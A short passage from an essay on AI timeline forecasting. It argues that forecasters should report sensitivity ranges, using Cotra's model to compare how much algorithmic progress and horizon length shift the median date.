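Finally, the forecaster should report how far the median date moves when each input varies from the low end of its range to the high end. Alexander suggested that this would have flagged algorithmic progress in 2020, but that depends on the range Cotra would have chosen. With the medium horizon and 3.6-fold total growth as the baseline, varying algorithmic progress from 1.2-fold to 1.7-fold a year moves the date by five years, while switching from the short horizon to the long one moves it by almost 13. Algorithmic progress would have looked less important than the horizon, and even a range that reached threefold would have moved the date by less than ten years. So readers should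 also ask where the ranges came from, especially when an input relies on a single study of a different task.
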